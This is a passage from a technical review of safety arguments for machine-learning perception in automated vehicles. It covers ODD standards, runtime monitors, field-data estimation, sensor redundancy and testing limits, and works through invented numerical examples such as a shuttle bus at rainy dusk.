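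When a single model drives the car, a functional argument has to set its requirements for the whole vehicle. Engineers can still require the car to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing, but they can't require it to locate that pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, because it reports no position. The SimLingo case still includes a claim from the older approach, that the system processes camera information properly, but there is no separate output on which to test it. The model's commentary is a poor substitute, since a model can describe a pedestrian correctly and still fail to stop. Enlarged bounding boxes and perception contracts can't be used either, because they need a learned component that passes its output to a fixed one.

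A performance-level argument is still possible, but it takes more work to support. The safety contract can still limit how often the output is unacceptable, but the output is now an action, and whether an action was acceptable may depend on what other road users do next. Engineers can no longer replay old recordings in place of test driving, because once the new model steers differently from the recorded car, the rest of the recording doesn't show what the model would encounter. Each new version therefore needs new test driving or a simulator that engineers can show to be realistic.

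Containment holds up best, because an independent emergency brake with its own sensors can stop the car whatever the driving model does. Engineers can argue for that brake as a component, much as Borg and colleagues did for SMIRK. But they couldn't simply reuse the SMIRK argument. Its hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, and in a car that drives itself there may be nobody ready to do so.

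## Evidence from operation: stating the context and checking that it holds

Engineers write a safety argument for one context, but a vehicle can leave that context, and the context can change after release. The three styles of argument need different statements of context, so a change may invalidate one argument but not another.

| Style | Statement of context it needs | What goes wrong if the statement is false |
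|---|---|---|
| Performance-level | A scope of use with a probability for each kind of input | The measured failure rate no longer matches the real one |
| Functional | Assumptions about the environment and the sensors | The component can meet all its requirements and the vehicle can still be unsafe |
| Insufficiency-based | A map from triggering conditions to the weaknesses they expose and the measures against them | Nobody has prepared a measure for a condition that is missing from the map |

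### A rainy dusk

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shuttle bus may miss no more than 0.1% of the pedestrians it encounters. Its detector misses 5% of them at dusk in the rain and 0.05% at all other times. If rainy dusk accounts for 1% of encounters, the average miss rate is

**0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05% = 0.0995%**

The detector meets the target on average, although its miss rate at rainy dusk is fifty times the target. If the operator extends the evening timetable and rainy dusk grows to 5% of encounters, the average miss rate rises to about 0.3%, three times the target. This happens without any change to the network or to the ODD, which included rain and dusk from the start.

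There was hardly any margin, because the average exceeds 0.1% once the share of rainy dusk passes 1.01%. A 1% share over a year could mean 5% in November and almost none in June. The detector would then meet its target over the year, even though its average in November was three times the target.

The same facts affect a functional argument differently. If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 0.1% in every combination of conditions within the ODD, the detector fails it however rare rainy dusk is, and the new timetable makes no difference. A false assumption about the sensors, however, can invalidate this argument. For example, the camera might need longer exposures in poor light and deliver 15 images per second instead of the assumed 30. A detector that misses no more than one frame in five would still meet the rule from the crossing example, but a car at 60 km/h would travel 5.6 metres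 during five frames instead of 2.8.

In an insufficiency-based argument, the map has an entry for rainy dusk, which might list too few dusk images in the training data as the cause and a comparison with radar as the measure. To bring the miss rate from 5% down to 0.1%, the radar has to catch 98% of the misses at rainy dusk, a figure that also stays the same however often rainy dusk occurs. But the misses might really come from headlights reflected on wet asphalt. The same reflections occur at night, for which the map has no entry, so nobody has checked how well the radar works then.

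### Writing the context down

Two recent standards help engineers describe an ODD consistently. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions and for the format of ODD definitions that use it. The British guide PAS 1883, which BSI (2025) revised to support the ISO standard, adds examples and explains the grammar of these definitions.

In April 2025, ASAM released OpenODD, a standard that makes these descriptions machine-readable (ASAM, 2025). An engineer can write rules that include or exclude particular conditions, for example in a spreadsheet, and convert them to another format without changing their meaning. The standard also covers the current operational domain, which describes the conditions a vehicle is in at a given moment. Software can compare this with the ODD while the vehicle drives. ASAM also intends the format to hold statistics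 on how often each attribute value occurs and how well a vehicle performs under it, which a statement that the ODD includes rain and dusk does not provide.

ISO 34503 doesn't specify how to monitor the attributes, and a list of permitted attributes doesn't show how they affect the component. The shuttle's ODD could set limits on rain intensity and low light that are each reasonable on their own. The format allows a rule that excludes the combination, but somebody first has to know that the combination is dangerous. To fix the problem, they also have to know its cause. Drops on the lens call for a wiper, unfamiliar umbrellas for more training data, and reflections perhaps for a different camera.

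Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive the ODD attributes for a self-parking car from hazards. They begin with a graph that links each ability of the car to what it depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on weather, sun angle and illumination. A fault tree then traces the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions, so every attribute in the ODD has a recorded reason for being there. They divide each condition into numerical classes. Fog has five, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres, and rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres per hour.

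The boundaries are harder to justify. Domain experts traditionally set them by hand, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) aims to derive the whole ODD from data alone. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs with a decision tree learned from simulated drives, but some of the published rules make no physical sense. In one range of lighting and sun angle, a car is outside the ODD between 44 and 57 km/h, but inside it above 57 km/h if the rain is no heavier than 1.84 centimetres per hour. A monitor that applied these rules could therefore treat a car as having left its ODD because it slowed down. Above 57 km/h in heavier rain, the car is inside the ODD if visibility is 2.6 kilometres or less and outside it if visibility is better. The tree has probably picked up chance patterns in the simulated drives.

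### Causal models of the context

Researchers at the University of York want to supply the missing explanation with a causal model. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, contrasts causal models with the "world models" that AI systems learn in order to predict what happens next. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes if only visibility gets worse, and correlations in recorded data may not reveal this.

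Suppose, for example, that fog reduces the distance at which a detector finds pedestrians to 35 metres. With the braking assumed in the crossing example, a car needs 25 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 44 metres from 80 km/h. If the human drivers in the recorded data always slowed to 60 km/h in fog, the data contain no collisions in fog. A model that learned only correlations could then predict that fog is harmless, even though an automated car that kept to 80 km/h would hit the pedestrian.

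A structural causal model writes each quantity as a function of its direct causes:

**detection distance = f(visibility, state of the lens)**

**stopping distance = g(speed, road surface)**

**collision possible if stopping distance > detection distance**

Engineers can set visibility to a new value, leave speed as it is and calculate the consequence, even if that combination never occurred in the data. They can also work backwards from the last line to a requirement, such as a maximum speed for each level of visibility.

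*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models of this kind that also contain fixed constraints and probabilities. Engineers would use the same model for hazard analysis, for deriving requirements and for monitoring during operation, so that they could trace a limit in the monitor to the hazard behind it. The paper's driving examples concentrate on hazard analysis and requirements. Experiments are needed to test whether the models make monitoring more reliable.

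For the shuttle bus, such a model could link the map of triggering conditions to the operational profile. It would show that rain and low light act together on the detector, and that the timetable determines how often they coincide. But a causal model, like a list of weaknesses, can be incomplete. If it omits the arrow from wet asphalt to reflected headlights, its estimates will be precise but wrong.

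### Noticing that the context no longer holds

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a monitor can compare the vehicle's situation with its stated context. They developed in separate research communities. The right-hand column applies them to the shuttle bus.

| Monitor | What it checks | At rainy dusk |
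|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Whether measured conditions, such as rain and light, lie within the ODD | No alarm, because the ODD includes both |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | Whether the input differs substantially from the training data | Perhaps no alarm, because the training data contain some rainy dusks |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | Whether the network is likely to be wrong on this input | An alarm, if the monitor works |

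The differences matter because, as Dario and colleagues point out, a network can be right about an input unlike anything in its training data and wrong about a familiar one. An ODD monitor can also miss gaps inside the ODD, because the training data, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes it, only approximates the ODD and leaves parts of it uncovered. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign may be inside it and still be outside anything the network has learned.

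Most out-of-distribution monitors are for networks that classify a whole image, and Dario and colleagues found very few for object detection. A pedestrian detector needs a monitor designed for object detection, because a street scene can look normal except for one person with an umbrella.

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle has to respond. It may stop in a safe place, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre, or continue with reduced abilities, for example at a lower speed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) reviews studies in which when and how the vehicle stopped affected safety after a fault, so a plan to stop also has to cover the timing and the stopping strategy.

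If a vehicle leaves its ODD undetected, it may keep driving normally until something else fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that can still drive but can no longer carry out its minimal risk manoeuvre. If an error then occurs, whether the vehicle stops safely could be a matter of luck. The paper also notes that sharp limits cause problems. If the ODD ends at 90% humidity and the actual humidity is close to that, the vehicle may cross the boundary many times in a short period. Engineers could use separate limits for leaving and re-entering, say 90% and 85%, but the vehicle would then stay out of service somewhat longer than necessary.

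### An estimate for each input

A monitor can estimate how likely the network's current output is to be wrong, instead of giving a yes-or-no alarm. An uncertainty wrapper does this from outside the network. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), it separates three sources of uncertainty: errors the network makes even on good inputs, poor quality of the current input, and the possibility that the vehicle is outside the intended scope.

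Engineers estimate the first source by ordinary testing. For the second, a decision tree uses factors such as rain and light to divide the scope into areas with similar error rates. For the third, the wrapper might check the car's GPS position against the region where the developers intended the component to operate. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names wrappers and conformal prediction as two such external methods that can give statistical guarantees.

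For the shuttle bus, the tree would have a branch for rainy dusk with an error rate of 5%. If the bus also has a 1% chance of being out of scope, and we assume the detector always fails there, the combined figure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or about 6%. A vehicle could slow down whenever this figure exceeds a limit. But a tree gives every input within an area the same estimate, so a slight change in the light can make the estimate jump from 0.05% to 5%. The 2022 study investigates ways to soften these jumps.

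Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. They convert the fault tree for the parking car into such a graph and add the quality of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the detector's uncertainty. They estimate this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the detector several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. During driving, the car enters its observations, such as rain, into the graph, which updates the confidence in each part of the safety argument.

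This connects the safety case to the current weather, but the result depends on the probabilities in the graph. Experts supply many of the initial values, and data may refine them later. The measure of how well the data cover the relevant situations is also questionable. It divides the number of relevant samples by the total number of samples, so a thousand images of the same rainy car park would get the maximum score of 1. Someone also has to check the graph's calibration before a car can rely on its probabilities.

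### Joining test results with checks in use

The measures above help a performance-level argument only if engineers can include them in the calculation. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to do this for a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The target is a probability of at most 0.002 that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car, with a confidence of 99.99%. Their formula, in simplified notation, is

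**P(missed without warning) ≤ t · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − s)**

Here t is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing and o is the probability that the car uses the component outside its scope. The share of misses that a check catches during driving is d, and s is the share of out-of-scope uses that another check catches. The formula assumes that the component always fails outside its scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything that lies there. (Strictly, d should apply only to use within the scope, but here the difference is less than one in a million.)

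Kläs and colleagues add the terms one at a time and calculate how high t may be:

| Included in the calculation | Highest permitted t | Highest permitted t if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope, with probability 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A check that caught 85 of 200 misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| A GPS check that notices 99% of trips abroad | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

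The check in the third row caught 42.5% of the misses, but because there were only 200 misses, the formula can use at most about 30%. The GPS check counts for 49.5% because trips abroad make up only half of the out-of-scope uses, and the check can't detect the rest, which come from changes such as new sign designs. The figures in the right-hand column are based on the assumption that every wrong label hides a miss.

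The example also shows how hard the limits are to meet. A detector that misses 200 of 100,000 signs has an upper bound of about 0.0026 at this confidence level, slightly above even the highest limit, so it would fail. Doubling the number of test images at the same miss rate would lower the bound to about 0.0024, and the detector would meet that limit. But if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the limit is 0.0015, below the detector's measured miss rate of 0.002, and no number of additional images with equally poor labels would help.

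The probability of leaving the scope, o, is estimated from data on where the fleet has driven and how often signs change, and from expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues treat it as growing over time, since roads and signs gradually come to differ from those in the test data. A performance-level argument that includes this term is therefore valid only for a limited time. Without the last two checks, a detector with a test bound of 0.0015 meets the target only while o is at most 0.0005.

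### The monitor needs a bound too

Every monitor needs its own evidence, because a monitor can also be wrong. Adding a second monitor to check the first doesn't remove this need, since the second would need checking too. But evidence about a monitor isn't necessarily as hard to obtain as evidence about the detector, so adding a monitor may do more than move the problem.

Suppose that the shuttle bus stops running whenever a monitor recognises rainy dusk. With rainy dusk at 5% of encounters, and with missed pedestrians counted over all encounters, the average stays within 0.1% if the monitor recognises at least 79% of them:

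**0.05 × (1 − 0.79) × 5% + 0.95 × 0.05% = 0.1%**

The detector has to be right 99.9% of the time, but the monitor only has to be right 79% of the time. If the monitor recognised thirteen out of thirteen rainy dusks, on separate evenings, that would demonstrate the 79% with 95% confidence. The monitor's task is also simpler, because a rain gauge and a light meter can measure the conditions it has to recognise, whereas no instrument can measure whether a patch of pixels is a person.

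The calculation assumes that the detector is no worse on the evenings the monitor misses than on the others. This assumption is more plausible with a separate rain sensor than with a monitor that shares the detector's camera, because drops on the lens could affect both.

The objection is much stronger for monitors that look for anything unfamiliar. Kläs and colleagues know of no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for these advanced out-of-scope detectors. Engineers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on inputs from within the scope, and they can compare detectors on selected inputs from outside it. But they have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs, so they can't tell what share of them the detector catches. A GPS check is different because the borders of Germany are known. Kläs and colleagues recommend using the advanced detectors as a last line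 of defence and giving them no credit in the calculation.

False alarms also need a limit, because a bus that stops unexpectedly in traffic creates a hazard. If the monitor wrongly classifies 1% of ordinary encounters as rainy dusk, a bus that meets a thousand people a day could make about ten unnecessary stops daily.

A bound on a monitor can also stop holding during operation. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, propose that developers build the safety argument together with the vehicle and keep revising it after release. Their example is the argument that an automated vehicle responds safely when it leaves its ODD. One figure developers would track in operation is how often the snowfall detector misses snow. If this rate rises above the value in the safety case, developers can identify which claim is no longer supported before anyone is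 hurt.

### Learning from the field

Data from operation can also correct the estimates made before release, and some of these corrections take little effort. An operator can notice that rainy dusk has risen from 1% to 5% of encounters by counting the encounters that occur then, without establishing which pedestrians the detector missed. After 1,000 encounters, the count would be about 50 instead of 10.

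To update the miss rate itself, engineers can run a component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but does not influence the vehicle. They then need another source, such as a person or a better sensor, to establish who was there. They also have to keep the results for each situation separate. Under the original timetable, the shuttle's detector would miss about ten people in 10,000 encounters, which matches the target rate, but about five of them would be among the 100 people it met at rainy dusk.

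In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) developed a method for this kind of record. It divides the ODD into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. Each situation has its own safety contract and its own opinion in subjective logic about how often the component fulfils it. The method combines these opinions into an overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations. With an 80% probability of rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in the rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

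In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles, the estimates converged on the failure rates that the researchers had set. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a detector tested on BDD100K, a large collection of American street images. The results for people were:

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
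| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure doesn't show how far recall falls in fog. The last row is based on only 22 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 44%. Herd and colleagues see this result as a reason to test more or to keep the vehicle out of such conditions. Even the top of the interval is far below the recall in clear weather, but the 22 people may come from just a few images, in which case the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

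The paper also reports that weighting the situations gives the same overall recall as pooling but 21 times the uncertainty, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±2.8 percentage points instead of ±0.6. It concludes that the pooled estimate is overconfident. But when the shares of the situations and the recall in each come from the same random sample, ordinary probability theory gives almost the same interval for both methods. The extra width comes mainly from how subjective logic combines opinions. The better reason to distrust the pooled figure is that it applies only while the mix of situations stays the same, as the rainy dusk example shows.

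The method depends on knowing which situation each result belongs to. If the record wrongly assigns 1% of the clear-daytime results to fog at dawn or dusk, this adds about 42 people, most of whom the detector found, and the estimated recall in fog rises from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues tested errors of this kind and also found that they make rare, difficult situations look better. They report that the uncertainty grows at the same time, which would warn the engineers. But by the paper's own formula the uncertainty should shrink, from 0.083 to 0.030, because the misplaced results count as additional evidence, so it would not warn the engineers that the estimate is too high.

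Data on rare situations also accumulate slowly. A failure-free test of the 0.1% target requires 3,000 encounters at rainy dusk. If these make up 1% of all encounters, the shuttle would need about 300,000 encounters to collect them. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic ODD with dozens of conditions would leave many situations with almost no data. Situations that nobody has defined don't appear in the record.

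Herd and colleagues also note that their method never reduces the weight of old evidence. For example, a detector might have missed 3 of 3,000 pedestrians in some situation before an ageing lens raised its miss rate to 1%. After another 300 encounters and 3 more misses, the overall miss rate would be 0.18%, less than a fifth of the current one. Giving recent results more weight would reveal the change sooner, but it would also widen the intervals for rare situations, where most of the evidence is old.

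## What each argument entitles one to claim, and how they combine

Engineers could use any of the three styles of argument for Burton's pedestrian detector, and each would lead to a different conclusion, even with the same network on the same roads. The claims in the table use an invented target and the requirements from the crossing example.

| | Performance-level | Functional | Insufficiency-based |
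|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the claim | Within the ODD, the detector fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence | Up to 50 metres away, the detector finds each pedestrian on or near the crossing in four of any five frames, and places them to within 50 centimetres | The team has found the detector's kinds of weakness and has reduced or contained each one until the remaining risk is acceptable |
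| What would refute it | Too many failures in a representative sample | A confirmed breach of a requirement, or a hazard that the requirements don't cover | A serious weakness missing from the list, or a remedy that doesn't work |
| What it leaves open | Which pedestrians the detector misses | Everything that nobody required | How often the detector fails overall |
| Who can check it | A statistician with new test data and no access to the network | Engineers who know the vehicle and its hazards | Machine-learning specialists with access to the network and its training data |

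The last row matters to regulators. An outside laboratory can test a claimed failure rate without seeing inside the network, as long as it knows how often each condition occurs on the road. To check how a team dealt with the weaknesses it listed, the laboratory needs the training data and the network, which a manufacturer may regard as trade secrets. Without them, it can still show that the list is incomplete by finding a serious weakness that isn't on it.

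In an invented example, the detector never recognises people in wheelchairs, who account for 1 in 2,000 encounters, and misses 1 in 10,000 other people. Its overall failure rate is 6 in 10,000, which is within the target. A test of 50,000 encounters would produce about 30 failures and support an upper bound of about 8 in 10,000, so the detector would pass. But the rate is an average over everybody, so one cannot infer from it the risk to a particular person, such as a wheelchair user, whom the detector always misses.

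The functional argument could also succeed. If the engineers defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the detector breaks no requirement when it misses somebody in a wheelchair, and it could pass every test derived from the requirements.

An insufficiency-based argument helps wheelchair users if the team has listed wheelchairs as a weakness of the component. Suppose the team lists twenty weaknesses, including this one, and reduces the miss rate for each to 2%. If the twenty conditions make up 1% of encounters, they contribute 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If they make up 20%, they contribute 0.4 points, four times the whole target of 0.1%. The team can't tell from the list alone how common the conditions are, and misses from unlisted weaknesses add to the total.

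Each style can supply something another lacks. Requirements define what counts as a failure, testers use a list of weaknesses to decide which groups to count separately, and the counts show how much each weakness matters. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, likewise expect the types of claim, argument and evidence in a real safety case to overlap. Engineers still have to decide how to combine the parts to support a single conclusion.

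### A target and a duty to improve

One solution is to split the safety case near the top into two claims. The first is that the component meets a numerical target with stated confidence. The second is that the team has reduced the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A safety case needs both. Even the best available traffic-sign classifier might misclassify 1 stop sign in 200, and a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. A team could also meet its target but leave out an easy improvement that would have prevented further accidents.

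An example is a mobile robot that carries material around a factory. Forklift drivers adjust their speed and distance to the people around them, and they notice eye contact and hand signals. To work as flexibly, the robot needs a learned component that recognises whether a person has seen it and is giving way. The dangerous mistake is to detect such a signal when nobody has given one. The component should therefore make this mistake in at most one of N cases, and the team might demand 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. With N = 1,000, that takes about 9,200 test cases in which the person did not give way, with no false detections.

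The team then argues over the phases of the component's life. Some phases support only one of the two claims:

| Phase | Supports the target | Supports the duty to reduce risk | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes | Define the signal, the workplaces and the limit of one in N |
| Construction | No | Yes | Keep trying new training settings while they bring a reasonable improvement |
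| Analysis | No | Yes | Find out when false detections occur and improve the model |
| Testing | Yes | No | Count false detections in representative data that nobody has used before |
| Operation | Yes | Yes | Notice poor light or a change of use, and collect data for the next version |

Separating analysis from testing keeps the final test data unused. The structure also lets the team work without the thresholds that insufficiency-based arguments lack. Nobody knows what level of neuron coverage is enough, so instead of setting one, the team monitors what each measure achieves and stops when further effort brings little improvement. This is workable, but progress may stall because of the team's methods rather than the limits of the technology. For example, five rounds of retraining might bring no further improvement even though a second camera would halve the false detections.

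Arguing over phases also ensures that the team examines each one. The team may miss weaknesses within a phase, however, so the objection about incomplete lists still applies to the second claim.

Critics can attack both claims. Engineers don't yet know enough about which safety measures work and how best to combine them, so a team can't be sure it has done everything practicable. There is also little practical experience to support numerical targets derived from human driving or ordinary mortality. The best available reply is to collect data from operation and from similar products, and strengthen the argument as the data accumulate. But those data come from robots already working among people, so they support the second version of a safety case more than the first.

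### A contract above a list of weaknesses

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* combines the styles differently. Its top claim is the safety contract, including the permitted failure rate. The strategy beneath it is insufficiency-based, so the team has to show that it has identified the causes of insufficiencies and minimised or contained them. Five claims follow, listed here with questions one would ask in the wheelchair user's case.

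| Subject of the claim | What the team has to show | Question about wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The requirements are complete and consistent, and the designers of the wider system know the component's limits | Does "pedestrian" include them? |
| Data | The training and test data suit the task, are independent of each other and have accurate labels | Do both sets contain enough of them? |
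| Design | The chosen model can meet the requirements, and other parts of the system contain its remaining errors | Can radar catch those the network misses? |
| Evaluation | The trained model meets its requirements and has the necessary properties, such as robustness | How often does the network find them? |
| Operation | The team can detect and correct new weaknesses after release | Does retraining on new types of wheelchair make the network worse at finding other people? |

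This structure uses all three styles of argument. The guarantees at the top come from a functional argument, the permitted failure rate requires a performance-level argument, and the five claims address insufficiencies.

The paper applies its scale of uncertainty to a pedestrian detector and finds a severe problem in the first claim, because nobody fully understands what makes something a pedestrian. As one remedy, it suggests requiring the detector to find every obstacle, human or not. That would protect the wheelchair user even if nobody on the team had thought of wheelchairs. However, a car that can't distinguish people from objects can't predict which obstacles may move into the road.

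According to the paper, a convincing argument may be possible if the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the component well, as with the tyre-noise classifier, or if the component is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the component are all highly uncertain, the paper calls a convincing argument "not conceivable" with current methods. A deep network that detects pedestrians on unrestricted city streets seems to belong in this last group. The paper advises starting under tighter restrictions and relaxing them as evidence from operation accumulates.

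The two structures use the measured failure rate differently. If the safety case makes two separate claims, a reviewer can reject the numerical one without judging the rest. This is an advantage for the factory robot, because a test of 9,200 cases can support its target. For a target of one failure in a million encounters, testing alone is impractical, so other evidence has to support part of the claim. The contract structure allows this, but it has no rule for how much a good specification or well-chosen data should count towards the number, so it still requires Burton's "leap of faith".

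### Sharing the burden among sensors

Engineers can also demand less of each learned component and rely more on the system around it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The paper uses example figures chosen for clarity rather than realism.

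In the first example, a car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian in time. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. The estimated failure probability of each sensor is its number of misses plus one, divided by 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

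**p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃**

If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the three sensors as one closed system, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

This estimate is an average over the plausible failure rates, not an upper bound like those in a performance-level argument. Replacing each sensor's estimate in the formula with its 95% upper bound gives about 6 in 100,000.

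The reduction in testing grows as the target becomes stricter. In the second example, the system encounters a car stopped partly in the lane once in 50 hours of driving, and one collision in ten would cause an injury of the relevant severity. If the limit is one such injury in a billion hours, the system may fail in at most 5 of 10 million of these situations. Testing this directly would take about two million successful trials. With three equally good and independent sensors, each may fail about 4 times in 10,000, and about 2,450 trials without a failure would support that estimate, roughly 800 times fewer than the direct test.

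Each sensor has its own processing channel, which tracks objects, checks the distance and requests emergency braking if necessary. The car brakes only when two channels request it, so a single false detection can't cause an emergency stop. Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle, not just whether it does so in time, because late braking can still make a collision less severe.

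All these savings depend on failures being independent. Betschinske and colleagues describe a statistical model for voting systems, the beta-binomial, that allows for dependent errors. Under this model, a correlation of 0.01 between the channels' failures in the second example raises the system's failure rate to about 1.3 in 100,000, 25 times the target. Even a correlation of 0.0004 raises it to twice the target. Small separate tests can't reveal such a correlation, just as they can't reveal that spray could blind the camera and radar together.

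Research on how independent such channels are gives mixed results. Berk et al. (2017) found that majority voting makes it feasible to assess a perception system through testing, provided the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) reports that committees of up to five neural networks fell far short of the performance predicted for independent members, even after the researchers retrained the networks to make their errors more independent. Giving the networks different views of the same object, much as different sensors would, reduced the correlation more, but still not enough to achieve the full saving.

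Different sensors also don't fully duplicate one another. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* argues that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. This is especially important when sensors vote, because if fog blinds the camera and the lidar, those two outvote a radar that has correctly detected the obstacle.

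Werling and colleagues call their channels "mostly" independent. They assume full independence only in a first analysis and include a later step for dependent performance. For such a step, engineers need insufficiency-based evidence about common causes, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian from two sensors or a labelling mistake that affected the training of both channels.

### Testing without understanding

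Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't support claims of very high reliability, even for conventional systems. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is about one half. Testing one system against the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

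Aircraft manufacturers avoid this problem by having good reasons to believe that the system contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of that before testing, a given number of failure-free hours supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long, because a system without faults would never fail. A test of 10,000 hours could then cover the 100,000 hours that a small fleet might fly in its first year, and experience from that year could support the next prediction.

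This reasoning doesn't apply to learned components in the same way. Confidence that a system has no faults comes from understanding its design, and nobody understands a large perception network well enough to have that confidence. Engineers could start from a belief that the network's failure rate is low rather than zero, but Betschinske and colleagues note that there is no accepted way to derive such a belief from earlier experience.

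Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to surround a learned component with simpler systems that engineers can understand. A conventional navigation system can stop a drone from leaving its permitted airspace, however badly the learned controller behaves. A check on a pedestrian detector is harder to build because it also has to recognise what is on the road, and a second learned detector may fail on the same scenes as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are usually more reliable than single ones, but see no feasible way to validate that the systems fail independently.

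They also describe a case in which several sensors were not enough. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or another object, so it never established where she was going.

The best reply is that testing may be enough to support a more modest claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's figures show that testing alone can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, but they don't rule it out for one failure in a thousand encounters. Both consider a statistical test at that level demanding but perhaps feasible, if the sample and the labels are good. Designers can therefore look for a system in which no learned component has to be more reliable than that. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is a shuttle bus on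 its own fenced track, which doesn't need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

The reply is weaker on open roads. A simple emergency brake can respond to any obstacle ahead, so it would not have needed to decide whether the woman in Arizona was a cyclist. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted accidents into 37 categories, only some of which involve hitting something ahead. The brake could support a strong claim about those collisions, but not about the car as a whole.

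### Whether anyone can justify AI in a nuclear plant

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, raises objections to all three styles. On the missing specification, the report adds that engineers who could define the right output for every input could probably write conventional software instead, which is a problem for functional arguments. It also objects that retraining to correct one error changes the component's behaviour on all inputs and is likely to introduce new errors, which is a problem for insufficiency-based arguments. Finally, networks often violate the assumption that similar inputs produce similar outputs, which limits what tests can show.

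Adelard concludes that the difficulties of specification and testing are "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. It also considers making an AI component as reliable as conventional software currently infeasible.

The objection about testing is strongest against claims that cover every input, whereas a performance-level argument claims only a limit on how often failures occur. Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures of AI components as random, so its conclusion leaves room to claim a modest, measured failure rate, but not one as low as nuclear engineers expect of their most critical software.

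Adelard also replies that British nuclear operators have to show that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, not that every component is as reliable as conventional software. If a robot takes over work in a contaminated area, the risk it adds may be smaller than the risk to the worker it replaces. In other uses, such as design or maintenance, people can check the output before it matters. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system first, including its operators, and warns that human supervision works only if people can recognise an error and intervene in time.

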